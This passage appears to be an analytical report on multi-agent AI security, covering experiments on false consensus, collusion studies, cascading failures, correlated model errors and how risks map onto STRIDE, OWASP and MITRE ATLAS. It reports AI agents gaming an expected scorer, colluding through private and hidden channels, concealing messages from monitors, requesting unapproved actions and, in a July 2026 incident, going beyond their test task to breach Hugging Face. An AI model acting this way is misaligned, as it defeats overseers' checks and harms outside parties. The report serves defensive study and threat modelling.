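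In the agreement test, a coordinator saw three reports containing the same false, unsupported claim. When one publisher had written all three, the coordinator marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%). When several publishers had written them from the same source, it did so in 47 of 60 (78.3%). This was one of the study's eight main comparisons:

| What changed | Outcome measured | Without the change | With it | Adjusted p |
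|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several publishers, false claim | Unsupported verification | 75.0% | 78.3% | 1.00 |
| Several publishers, true claim | Unsupported verification | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Agents could publish reports | Agents downstream with a violation | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| Agents lost their earlier dialogue | Correct, supported decisions | 51.7% | 47.5% | 0.61 |
| Correction named dependent reports | Invalid decisions | 14.4% | 8.1% | 0.002 |
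| Same, with a reminder of permissions | Invalid decisions | 15.0% | 10.6% | 0.059 |
| Reminder added to a source-only correction | Invalid decisions | 14.4% | 15.0% | 1.00 |
| Reminder added to a correction naming dependent reports | Invalid decisions | 8.1% | 10.6% | 0.11 |

The p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Boots adjusted it for the eight comparisons he made. Only one result is clearly distinguishable from chance.

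The lack of an effect from extra publishers is weak evidence that agents resist false consensus. In the 30 event briefs, coordinators verified the false claim every time even with one publisher, so extra publishers couldn't raise the number of false claims verified. An effect could appear only in the 30 resource briefs, where that number rose from 15 to 17. Because the model accepted most unsupported claims from a single publisher, the experiment couldn't show whether a more careful model would reject a claim from one publisher but accept it from three.

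The result on publishing is also limited, because agents that couldn't publish reports still passed work to one another privately, which gave misleading claims another route. Of the 90 public reports that agents wrote, 21 presented false information as verified, and the measure of violations didn't capture this material. High error rates also make it harder to blame the attacker. In 70 trial runs with no misleading reports, only 38 networks completed the task without a factual or permission error.

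The clearest finding is that corrections worked better when they traced where the bad information had spread. After the misleading reports had circulated, 83 of 360 decisions were invalid. All twelve agents in each network then received a notice that the original source was unreliable. When the notice mentioned only the source, 52 decisions (14.4%) remained invalid. When it also listed the later reports that had relied on the source, 29 (8.1%) remained invalid, and report authors repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. Both versions went to the same agents, so the improvement didn't come from reaching more of them. It may have come partly from the longer notice giving more relevant detail, as Boots acknowledges. To send such a notice, a network needs a record of which reports drew on which sources, and agents don't always cite what influenced them.

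Correcting the facts did not stop agents from requesting unapproved actions. In every version of the correction, all 90 coordinators in the misled networks still requested an action that nobody had approved. Reminding agents what they were allowed to do made no difference. The false claims of approval may not have caused all these requests, since agents made permission errors in the clean runs too. None of the requests succeeded, because a gateway outside the agents checked each one against the actual permissions and blocked it.

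## What can go wrong when many agents act together?

In Boots's experiment, agents made permission errors even when nobody was misleading them. Groups of agents can do harm without an attacker, and some of that harm is beyond any single agent. Consider a wholesaler whose customers all use purchasing agents. Its warehouse could run empty in three ways:

- An attacker who controls 200 of the agents places fake orders.
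- The agents, without any instruction to do so, agree to buy up the stock and resell it at a higher price.
- A rumour of a shortage leads each agent to order an extra week's supply for its own shop, and the orders together cause the shortage.

Threat modellers who start from an adversary ask who might want to cause harm and what they could do. In the case of the rumour, there may be no adversary. Every account is genuine, every order is within its agent's permissions, and each shop would approve of what its agent did. The wholesaler will probably notice this risk only by starting from the loss, an empty warehouse, and asking what combinations of normal behaviour could cause it.

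*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the threat models behind developers' tests usually assume a malicious human user and leave out other agents. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when competitors fix prices.

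The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group having goals or abilities that its members lack), and weak multi-agent security. Only the last is mainly about attackers. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its operator is not enough, because capable agents with very similar goals can together produce a disastrous outcome even when each does what its operator wants.

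### Many agents under one attacker

An attacker with many agents can get around limits that apply to each agent separately. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, thousands of machines each send a little traffic and together overwhelm a website. Similarly, several agents with limited access could each collect a piece of information that looks harmless, and the attacker could combine the pieces to learn something confidential.

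Agents can also combine different abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and others, who split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker model that didn't. On one kind of task, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, but the weakness doesn't depend on their age, because a model given only a harmless part of a task has no reason to refuse it.

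An ordinary threat model can represent this kind of attack if the modeller treats all the agents as one adversary and adds up their access, abilities and posting limits.

### Collusion that nobody ordered

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of collusion that nobody ordered comes from programs simpler than language models. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. The owners asked only for profitable prices, and the algorithms adjusted prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations. The study describes this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to avoid competing.

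Experiments on language models differ in how strongly the researchers suggest the behaviour they are testing for. In a 2024 study of hidden messages that Hammond and colleagues describe, the researchers told one model to conceal a message from a monitor, and GPT-4 did so undetected 26% of the time. This measures how well GPT-4 can hide messages, not how likely it is to try without being told to. Hammond's own team ran an experiment they call unprompted, in which a small model wrote film reviews for another model to score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and never when it was told that people would do the scoring. But the researchers had first trained it on 120 documents that mentioned such manipulation.

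Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested nineteen models with less prompting. Their agents divided up shared work, such as software repairs or hospital transfers, by talking and then each choosing tasks. A formula, F, scored the group's combined choices. A subgroup counts as collusive if its choices lower that score by at least a set amount, Δ:

F(normal choices) − F(choices with the subgroup coordinating) ≥ Δ

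If a group normally scores 100 but scores 88 when two members coordinate separately, the loss is 12, so the pair is collusive for any Δ up to 12. A language model also read the conversations and judged whether the agents were colluding.

In some tests, the researchers gave the subgroup a hidden aim. In others, they gave two agents a private channel but no reason to misuse it. Most models showed some collusion even then, which Nakamura and colleagues call unprompted collusion.

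This result needs some caution because providing a private channel is itself a hint to use it, and the researchers describe the channel as a probe, not a normal feature of real systems. Their example of an unprompted private message is fairly innocent, with one agent claiming a job that suits its skills and proposing that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication. A lower group score could result from the side conversation distracting the agents, not from a secret shared aim.

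Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore overestimate the damage, and one that only checks actions would miss the plans to collude.

Removing private channels would not be enough to prevent collusion. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents found partners for collusion through clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being explicitly told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

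### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was told to break into a target program using one specified weakness and no other method. The test's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

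In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is a researcher at Redwood Research, another non-profit. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

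Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used. On 8 July, one of them used the service to ask for help. More than 50 agents were posting there within hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. They shared discoveries, claimed roles and set rules for who could change shared files. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with this agent.

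The agents soon worked out the answers the test expected, but held them back because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected. On 11 July, this effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part and obtained private data. Many of their runs stopped early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

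Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
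| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records. These figures are less certain than the number of messages because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail and could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One investigator semi-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

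The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. Ben Bernstein, a security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, blames the impossible tasks for triggering the incident. Those tasks explain why agents looked for ways to cheat, but not why so many joined an attack on another company.

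Whether this incident had an adversary depends on whose threat model is used. For Hugging Face, the agents were outside intruders, a threat any company should model. OpenAI would have needed to consider that the agents it was testing might work together through a service it had provided for another purpose. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues had called group-level agency among advanced AI agents speculative and knew of no example that posed an obvious risk.

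### When every agent follows its instructions

Pricing programs can cause harm without an attacker or any collusion. In 2011, two programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for about $24 million. This can happen if one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, to win customers, while the other always charges 30% more, perhaps because it has better reviews. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after 52 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the rival's price stayed fixed, so testing one program alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

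Small errors can also accumulate as agents pass work along. Hammond's team had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which an editor comparing each version with the last might accept every time. A newer model would probably lose less, but agents summarising one another's summaries on a network could form a chain much longer than eight rewrites.

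### Cascading failure

In a cascading failure, an error or outage spreads because agents depend on one another. Unlike a worm, it can spread without agents copying any text.

Take five agents that each process 20 orders an hour and can handle at most 24. If one stops, the other four must share 100 orders, or 25 each. That is more than they can handle, so they fail too. With n agents that each carry a load L, the group survives the loss of one only if each agent's capacity is at least

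nL / (n − 1)

If five agents share the work equally, each handling 20 orders an hour, and one fails, the remaining four must each handle 5 × 20 / 4 = 25. An agent that can handle 24 has a fifth more capacity than it normally needs, but the group can't survive a single failure because each remaining agent falls one order an hour short. The result is the same whether an attacker stops the first agent deliberately or its operator forgets to renew a subscription.

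Speed makes cascades harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs worsened this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues expect similar instability wherever agents act faster than the people supervising them. They also warn that the most dangerous point in a network may not be obvious. In power grids, for example, the line whose failure would bring down the network isn't always the largest or most heavily loaded.

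### Shared weaknesses

Operators often guard against errors by asking several agents to check the same work. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss 5% of errors will all miss the same error with a chance of

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000, if their mistakes are independent. If their mistakes coincide completely, the chance is 1 in 20, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

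Even a modest overlap in the errors reviewers miss removes most of the benefit of using several reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of errors. If a fifth of those misses are shared by all three and the rest are independent, all three miss about 1 error in 100, which is about 80 times the rate if all their misses were independent.

Measurements suggest that models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. These pairs are extreme examples, but the study also found that more accurate models tend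 to have more correlated errors. Replacing old reviewers with better ones may therefore reduce each reviewer's mistakes but make the remaining ones overlap more.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it with high confidence, so asking each model how sure it was would not have exposed the error. The sample is small, at least one comparison was not statistically significant, and some of the questions may have been faulty.

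Results like these depend on what the researchers count. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, so their agreement when both are wrong is 9/12, or 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the 28 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 9/28, or about 32%. For an operator using one model to check the other, the most useful number is the 12 questions that both got wrong, because independent errors would have produced only four on average.

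Neither comparison of errors covers the newest models. The concern is greatest where agents share a model, as most of the agents in the July incident did. After reading the same paper about the test, many of them held the same false belief about the scorer, and the thousands of messages they exchanged did not correct it. Agents that share a model and have read the same material can therefore repeat a mistake to one another even if no information cascade started it.

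### Coordination or common cause?

Sceptics can argue that much apparent coordination among agents has simpler causes. Copies of one model with similar instructions will often do the same thing at the same time. Hammond and colleagues point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Agents may also imitate what they see others doing, or obey a message because it reads like an instruction.

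The July incident offers some support for this view. Agents invented personal mailboxes on the board twice, about five hours apart and apparently independently. They also understood messages that should have been too cryptic for a newcomer. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of similar models working on similar tasks. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The journalist Harsh Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had already left one another notes during training runs in May. The investigators found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

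But a common cause can't explain everything the agents did. After the second mailbox appeared, another agent inspected one of the mailboxes and copied the idea, so the practice did spread through the board. Agents also took complementary roles. Some arranged for the board to receive information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, when it could help only the other agents. Imitation might explain why an agent joined the attack, but it doesn't easily explain this division of labour.

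Experiments could separate the explanations by changing what agents can see of one another:

| Test | If the cause is a shared model or prompt | If agents imitate | If agents coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all messages | The behaviour continues | It mostly stops | It mostly stops |
| Replace messages with ones from a different run | The behaviour continues | Agents copy the replacements | Joint plans fall apart |
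| Compare what each agent does | Similar actions | Similar actions, following what agents saw | Different actions that fit together |

Another test would be to send agents the same messages with a clear label saying that peers have no authority over them. If participation fell sharply, obedience would explain much of the earlier participation.

The right defence depends on why the agents act alike. Blocking a channel stops agents that depend on it, but it does little about agents that would all make the same choice anyway. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the July incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it again, and outside researchers have only the records to work from.

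## How do these risks map onto existing security frameworks?

Most security teams start a threat model from a framework they already use, so they can easily miss a risk that has no entry in it. Hugging Face could probably find most steps of the July 2026 break-in listed in existing catalogues of attacker behaviour. OpenAI would find it much harder to look up its side of the incident, in which agents it was testing separately began to cooperate.

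### What each framework is for

#### Threat lists

A threat list names things that can go wrong, so that designers can check a system against it. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 for ordinary software, has six entries. OWASP has written longer lists for agents. Its *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025) began with 15 threats, and its *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) applies them to systems with several agents. In December 2025 OWASP published a shorter list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*:

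| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses or inherits authority it should not have |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A skill, tool or other component is malicious or altered |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code its operator never intended |
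| Memory and Context Poisoning | Bad text corrupts what the agent remembers or retrieves |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent |
| Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose while appearing legitimate |

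Only two of the ten entries, inter-agent communication and cascading failures, require more than one agent. The other eight can arise when a single agent reads a hostile web page or uses a bad tool, though a network may make them worse.

#### Catalogues of attacker techniques

ATT&CK, which the non-profit MITRE maintains, records how attackers behave once they have chosen a target. It sorts their behaviour into tactics (what attackers are trying to achieve at each stage, such as stealing passwords) and techniques (how they do it). Investigators use these terms to describe an attack, and defenders use them to check which steps they could detect.

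According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. The release adds techniques that involve AI, as well as an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. Blocking a chokepoint can stop several attacks, so defenders have good reason to start with one.

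ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, a feature that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means real attackers have used it. An operator with little time can therefore start with the realized techniques.

#### Governance guidance

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that followed it would make someone responsible for each agent and decide how to measure the agent's failures, but would need another source for a list of attacks. NIST AI 100-2, last revised in 2025, supplies some of the vocabulary for such a list and classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

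In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents. In February, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions. The paper invites comments on a proposed project and sets no requirements. This work is relevant to impersonation and delegated authority, but better identity checks would do little about a false consensus or a cascading failure.

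### Eight network risks in three frameworks

The table gives the closest entries for each risk. Some matches are loose, and the last column gives the main thing each framework leaves out.

| Network risk | Closest in STRIDE | Closest in OWASP's Top 10 | Closest in ATLAS | What each leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of malicious instructions | Tampering | Agent Goal Hijack; Cascading Failures | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | All three: whether the outbreak grows or dies out |
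| Impersonation | Spoofing | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Impersonation | STRIDE and OWASP: false claims by a correctly identified agent. ATLAS: agents that imitate agents |
| Delegated authority | Elevation of privilege | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege Escalation | STRIDE and ATLAS: chains in which every step is permitted. OWASP: how to trace a chain across companies |
| Sybil reputation | Spoofing | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | STRIDE and OWASP: whether accounts are independent. ATLAS: ratings of agents |
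| Manufactured consensus | Tampering | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning | All three: whether several sources are really one |
| Collusion | Information disclosure, if agents pool secrets | Rogue Agents | AI Agent, if an attacker directs the group | STRIDE: harmful joint plans. OWASP: groups whose members each look normal. ATLAS: collusion without an attacker |
| Cascading failure | Denial of service | Cascading Failures | Impact | STRIDE and ATLAS: failures that nobody intended. OWASP: how much spare capacity is enough |
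| Platform compromise | Tampering; elevation of privilege | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Agent | All three: how many agents one change would reach |

Platform compromise is one of the easier risks to map. Moltbook's database exposed private data and let strangers alter posts. In STRIDE, these are information disclosure and tampering. An engineer who knew nothing about agents could have found the missing access rules, but might have underestimated what altered posts could do to agents that act on them.

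Impersonation is also fairly familiar. MITRE's *Impersonation* technique describes attackers who pose as a trusted person or organisation, such as an executive or a supplier. An agent with a name copied from a well-known company fits that description reasonably well. An agent that lies about its abilities under its own name does not, because it isn't posing as anyone else.

#### Spread

MITRE ATLAS describes the steps of a worm well. In the AgentWorm tests, the target accepted another agent's text as an instruction (*LLM Prompt Injection*), saved it among its standing rules (*Modify AI Agent Configuration*), and later repeated it to others (*LLM Prompt Self-Replication*). In this last technique, a prompt causes a model to copy that prompt into its output, where other models may read it. The worm that fetched further commands matches the *AI Agent* technique, in which attackers use a victim's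 own agent to retrieve and carry out their orders.

The entries in ATLAS, STRIDE and OWASP's list help a defender choose controls for each step of a worm's attack, but they can't show whether the worm will become an outbreak. That depends on its reproduction number, and so partly on how many agents read what each victim writes, which is a property of the network. A worm that soon dies out and one that reaches thousands of agents would have the same description in all three frameworks.

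#### Sybil reputation and manufactured consensus

STRIDE has no category for accounts that falsely appear to be independent of each other. The 40 false accounts that lifted an agent's rating from 2 to 4 misled others only by appearing to belong to different people. This wasn't spoofing, which means pretending to be someone else, because each account had its own name and valid key and didn't impersonate anyone in particular.

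The closest match in MITRE ATLAS is *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation*, in which attackers use established developer accounts with a real record of useful work. They attract genuine downloads and endorsements, often with harmless early versions, and introduce the malicious update later. This resembles the agent that completed 50 honest jobs before taking a £5,000 advance, and it applies directly to skill registries such as ClawHub. But it covers components that developers install, such as models and packages, and leaves out agents that rate one another.

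Manufactured consensus is even harder to map onto existing frameworks, because every message may be authentic. Several agents can repeat one misleading post in good faith, under their real identities and without anyone altering their messages. A modeller who examines the messages one at a time will find at most one bad source. To see that the apparent agreement comes from a single post, they have to compare the messages and trace where each agent got its information.

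#### Collusion

ATLAS catalogues adversaries' tactics, so it can describe how an attacker uses each agent when splitting a forbidden task among several. But if agents start cooperating on their own, as OpenAI's did in July, there may be no adversary to describe until they attack someone else.

OWASP's Rogue Agents entry is a closer match for these risks because an agent can go rogue without an outside attacker. But it is hard to decide which agent is the rogue. Two pricing agents that learn to avoid competing may each follow a reasonable rule, and their operators may be pleased with the profits. Customers lose money because of how the two agents behave together, so a reviewer who inspects either one alone could find nothing wrong.

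### Are the gaps in ATLAS real?

Several supposed gaps in ATLAS exist only in old versions. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics. ATLAS's data file, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, lists 16 for the next version, 5.1.0. The new tactic was Lateral Movement, moving from one compromised system to another, which MITRE created on 27 October. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* mentions agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

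A reviewer who used version 5.0.0 could therefore have correctly reported a gap that closed within weeks. But it would have been wrong to claim that ATLAS lacked a tactic for controlling compromised systems, because that version's 15 tactics already included Command and Control.

ATLAS now changes even faster. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it has moved to monthly releases. One project with 16 companies helped to produce or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. By the end of July, MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* listed a June 2026 version of ATLAS as the one used in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. Any comparison of frameworks should therefore state which versions it used, since a 2025 score for ATLAS may be too low a year later.

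ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so new entries can't extend it to harms that have no attacker. MITRE could add a technique for faking an agent's ratings, because someone has to fake them. If many honest purchasing agents rushed to buy at once, describing that risk would need a different kind of catalogue, because none of them would be attacking anything.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

The broadest attempt to measure these gaps is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information. It scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories: tool use by agents, data leaks, injected instructions, identity and origin, poisoned memory, unpredictable behaviour, abuse of trust, timing and monitoring problems, and workflow design.

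The team assembled an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work, then had a generative AI model look for threats to each part and explain how each threat differed from those already known for single models. A professional with an agentic AI certification from NVIDIA reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates for accuracy, and the team organised the risks into the 193 main threats. Finally, it scored every framework on every threat using a three-point scale.

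Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's agentic security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also ranked first for system design, while a responsible generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ranked first for development and operation. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism (the same agent may act differently each time), with a mean score of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

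#### What 65.3% means

If OWASP's 65.3% is the share of the 193 threats it covers (about 126), it contradicts the paper's claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. A framework's overall share is a weighted average of its shares in the nine categories, so a framework that covered 65.3% of all threats would have to cover at least 65.3% of at least one category.

The figure is more likely to be OWASP's mean score divided by the highest possible score. The scale appears to run from 1 to 3, since the weakest categories average just above 1 and the paper expects an average of at least 2. The mean would then be

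0.653 × 3 = 1.96

This is just below the expected minimum, so even the leading framework would have fallen short.

If the lowest score is 1, dividing by 3 also makes every framework look better than it is. A framework that scored 1 on all 193 threats, and so helped with none of them, would still receive 33.3%. A fairer measure is how far OWASP's mean lies between the lowest and highest scores:

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

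On this measure OWASP scores 48%, which fits the claim about majorities much better, though not perfectly. OWASP could still score above 2 in one category and lower in another, so either its nine category scores were very even or Nguyen and colleagues used a stricter definition of majority coverage. The same conversion gives averages of 12% for non-determinism and 17% for data leakage across the 16 frameworks.

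#### How much weight the scores can bear

A model generated most of the list of threats, and its instructions encouraged it to find differences between multi-agent and single-agent risks. Some of the differences are real. For example, an approval screen may show a person what the first agent intends but hide that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change a financial database. Other differences are slight. One of the 193 threats is that malicious software hijacks keyboard shortcuts in an approval window, which could happen just as easily with one agent or none.

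The percentage of listed threats that a framework covers depends heavily on how the threat model divides up the subject. The first category alone has separate entries for several ways an interface can hide what a tool does. If every entry counts equally, a framework scores higher for covering all of these than for covering self-replicating prompts, regardless of how much damage each is likely to cause. The results could change if another team grouped the same risks into 50 threats.

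The initial expert check also relied on one person, although the paper's summary refers to "domain experts". The team scored the frameworks itself and was still searching the research literature for each threat. Independent scorers might disagree about whether a broad heading such as Rogue Agents covers a specific threat such as collusion.

A framework with a low score may still do its own job well. NIST's risk framework, for example, is meant to help an organisation assign responsibility, not to list attacks on agents' shared memory. The ranking is more useful for choosing a starting checklist, and a list written for agents would plausibly come first. Small differences in score deserve little attention.

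Nguyen and colleagues include worms made of self-replicating prompts among attacks for which few catalogues of countermeasures exist. This gap holds up only in part, because ATLAS does describe the attack. But D3FEND, which suggests defences by linking an attack to the files, accounts and other items it affects, had no such links for this technique.

### Proposed additions to OWASP's multi-agent guide

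In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the OWASP guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed 17 more classes of threat. They judged that the guide omitted ten of these and partly covered the other seven. They wanted to anticipate threats from what is mathematically or physically possible, without waiting for incidents.

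OWASP's Top 10 came out later the same year and covers some of the same ground:

| Proposed threat | Example | In the December 2025 Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe delegation escalation | An agent meant only to check work inherits permission to carry out tasks | Covered under Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent invents a software function, and its checker accepts it out of trust | Covered in general terms under Cascading Failures |
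| Emergent collusion | A checker approves everything to keep the group's success rate high | Partly covered under Rogue Agents |
| Metric overfitting | Agents add certain keywords to their answers to pass an automatic test | Partly covered under Rogue Agents |
| Context distortion from monitoring | A security filter drops part of a query, and the database returns the wrong data | No entry of its own |
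| Multi-agent context confusion | A checker mixes up messages from agents with different roles | No entry of its own |

OWASP didn't necessarily take the overlapping ideas from the paper, since many researchers were discussing the same problems. It may also have left out a threat without rejecting the idea, because a list of ten has to combine or omit most specific threats. A detailed guide for modellers has more room for them.

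The proposals vary in quality. Context distortion is a useful addition because it covers harm caused by a defence, which threat lists that focus on attackers can easily miss. For example, a team that paraphrases all messages to stop agents from using hidden codes may also remove a detail that the receiving agent needs. Reasoning collapse, in which a vague plan leads another agent to attempt impossible actions, is closer to an ordinary reliability problem. Including it makes the guide more complete but may distract a security team from threats that only security controls can address.

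At least one proposal looks better after the events of 2026. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warned that agents might pursue the signals used to score them instead of doing the task correctly. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer they believed was watching them. A modeller who had taken the warning seriously might have asked what agents would do when they couldn't pass honestly, though the paper did not predict an attack on another company.

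The paper also suggests tests for a whole group of agents. One method delays or corrupts messages to see whether the other agents notice and recover. Another plants misleading content in a few agents and measures how far it spreads through networks of different shapes. Tests like these make a list entry much more useful because they give the operator a measurement from their own system.

### Are the old categories enough?

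Engineers who prefer established categories can argue that these apply to each interaction in a network. When an agent reads a post, calls a tool or hands over a task, the modeller can ask whether someone might forge the request, alter it or gain authority from it. Security teams already know how to do this kind of analysis. Most of the controls against AgentWorm fit this approach. Write-protecting the configuration file stops tampering, and a sandbox limits the authority that a stranger can gain through text the agent reads.

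The history of ATLAS gives this view some support. Of the 16 tactics in version 5.1.0, 14 have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK, including Lateral Movement. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are unique to ATLAS. MITRE has mostly covered attacks on AI by adding new techniques under existing tactics.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) argues instead that many risks come from how agents form beliefs, influence one another and delegate work, though it accepts that operators must secure models, tools and the computers they run on. Small errors can also spread between organisations. The paper proposes a four-layer framework for a population of interacting agents. One layer, compliance, covers ethical, legal and institutional limits on behaviour.

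*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) falls between these positions. It keeps familiar security concepts but describes each threat by four attributes: the part of the system affected, the trust boundary crossed, the security property violated, and the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested it. These attributes would describe AgentWorm more informatively than the single word "tampering", by listing the configuration file, the channel between agents, the integrity of the agent's instructions, and a group of OpenClaw agents.

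Even this description doesn't record the order of events or what caused what, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. The description would also be the same whether the worm reached two agents or 10,000, so adding detail to each entry doesn't solve the problem of scale.

The existing categories are probably enough for three of the eight risks in the table (impersonation, delegated authority and platform compromise) if the modeller follows each request from its origin to its final effect. They are not enough for the other five, which depend on facts that a reviewer could miss even after approving every interaction. Spread depends on how many agents each victim reaches, and cascading failure depends on how much work the remaining agents must absorb. Sybil reputation and manufactured consensus depend on whether apparently separate sources are independent. Collusion depends on the combined effect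 of the agents' choices.

Examining the whole group of agents, as well as each interaction, is a more important change than giving every network effect its own name. OWASP already has an entry called Cascading Failures, but a team could mark it as covered without calculating whether four agents can do the work of five.

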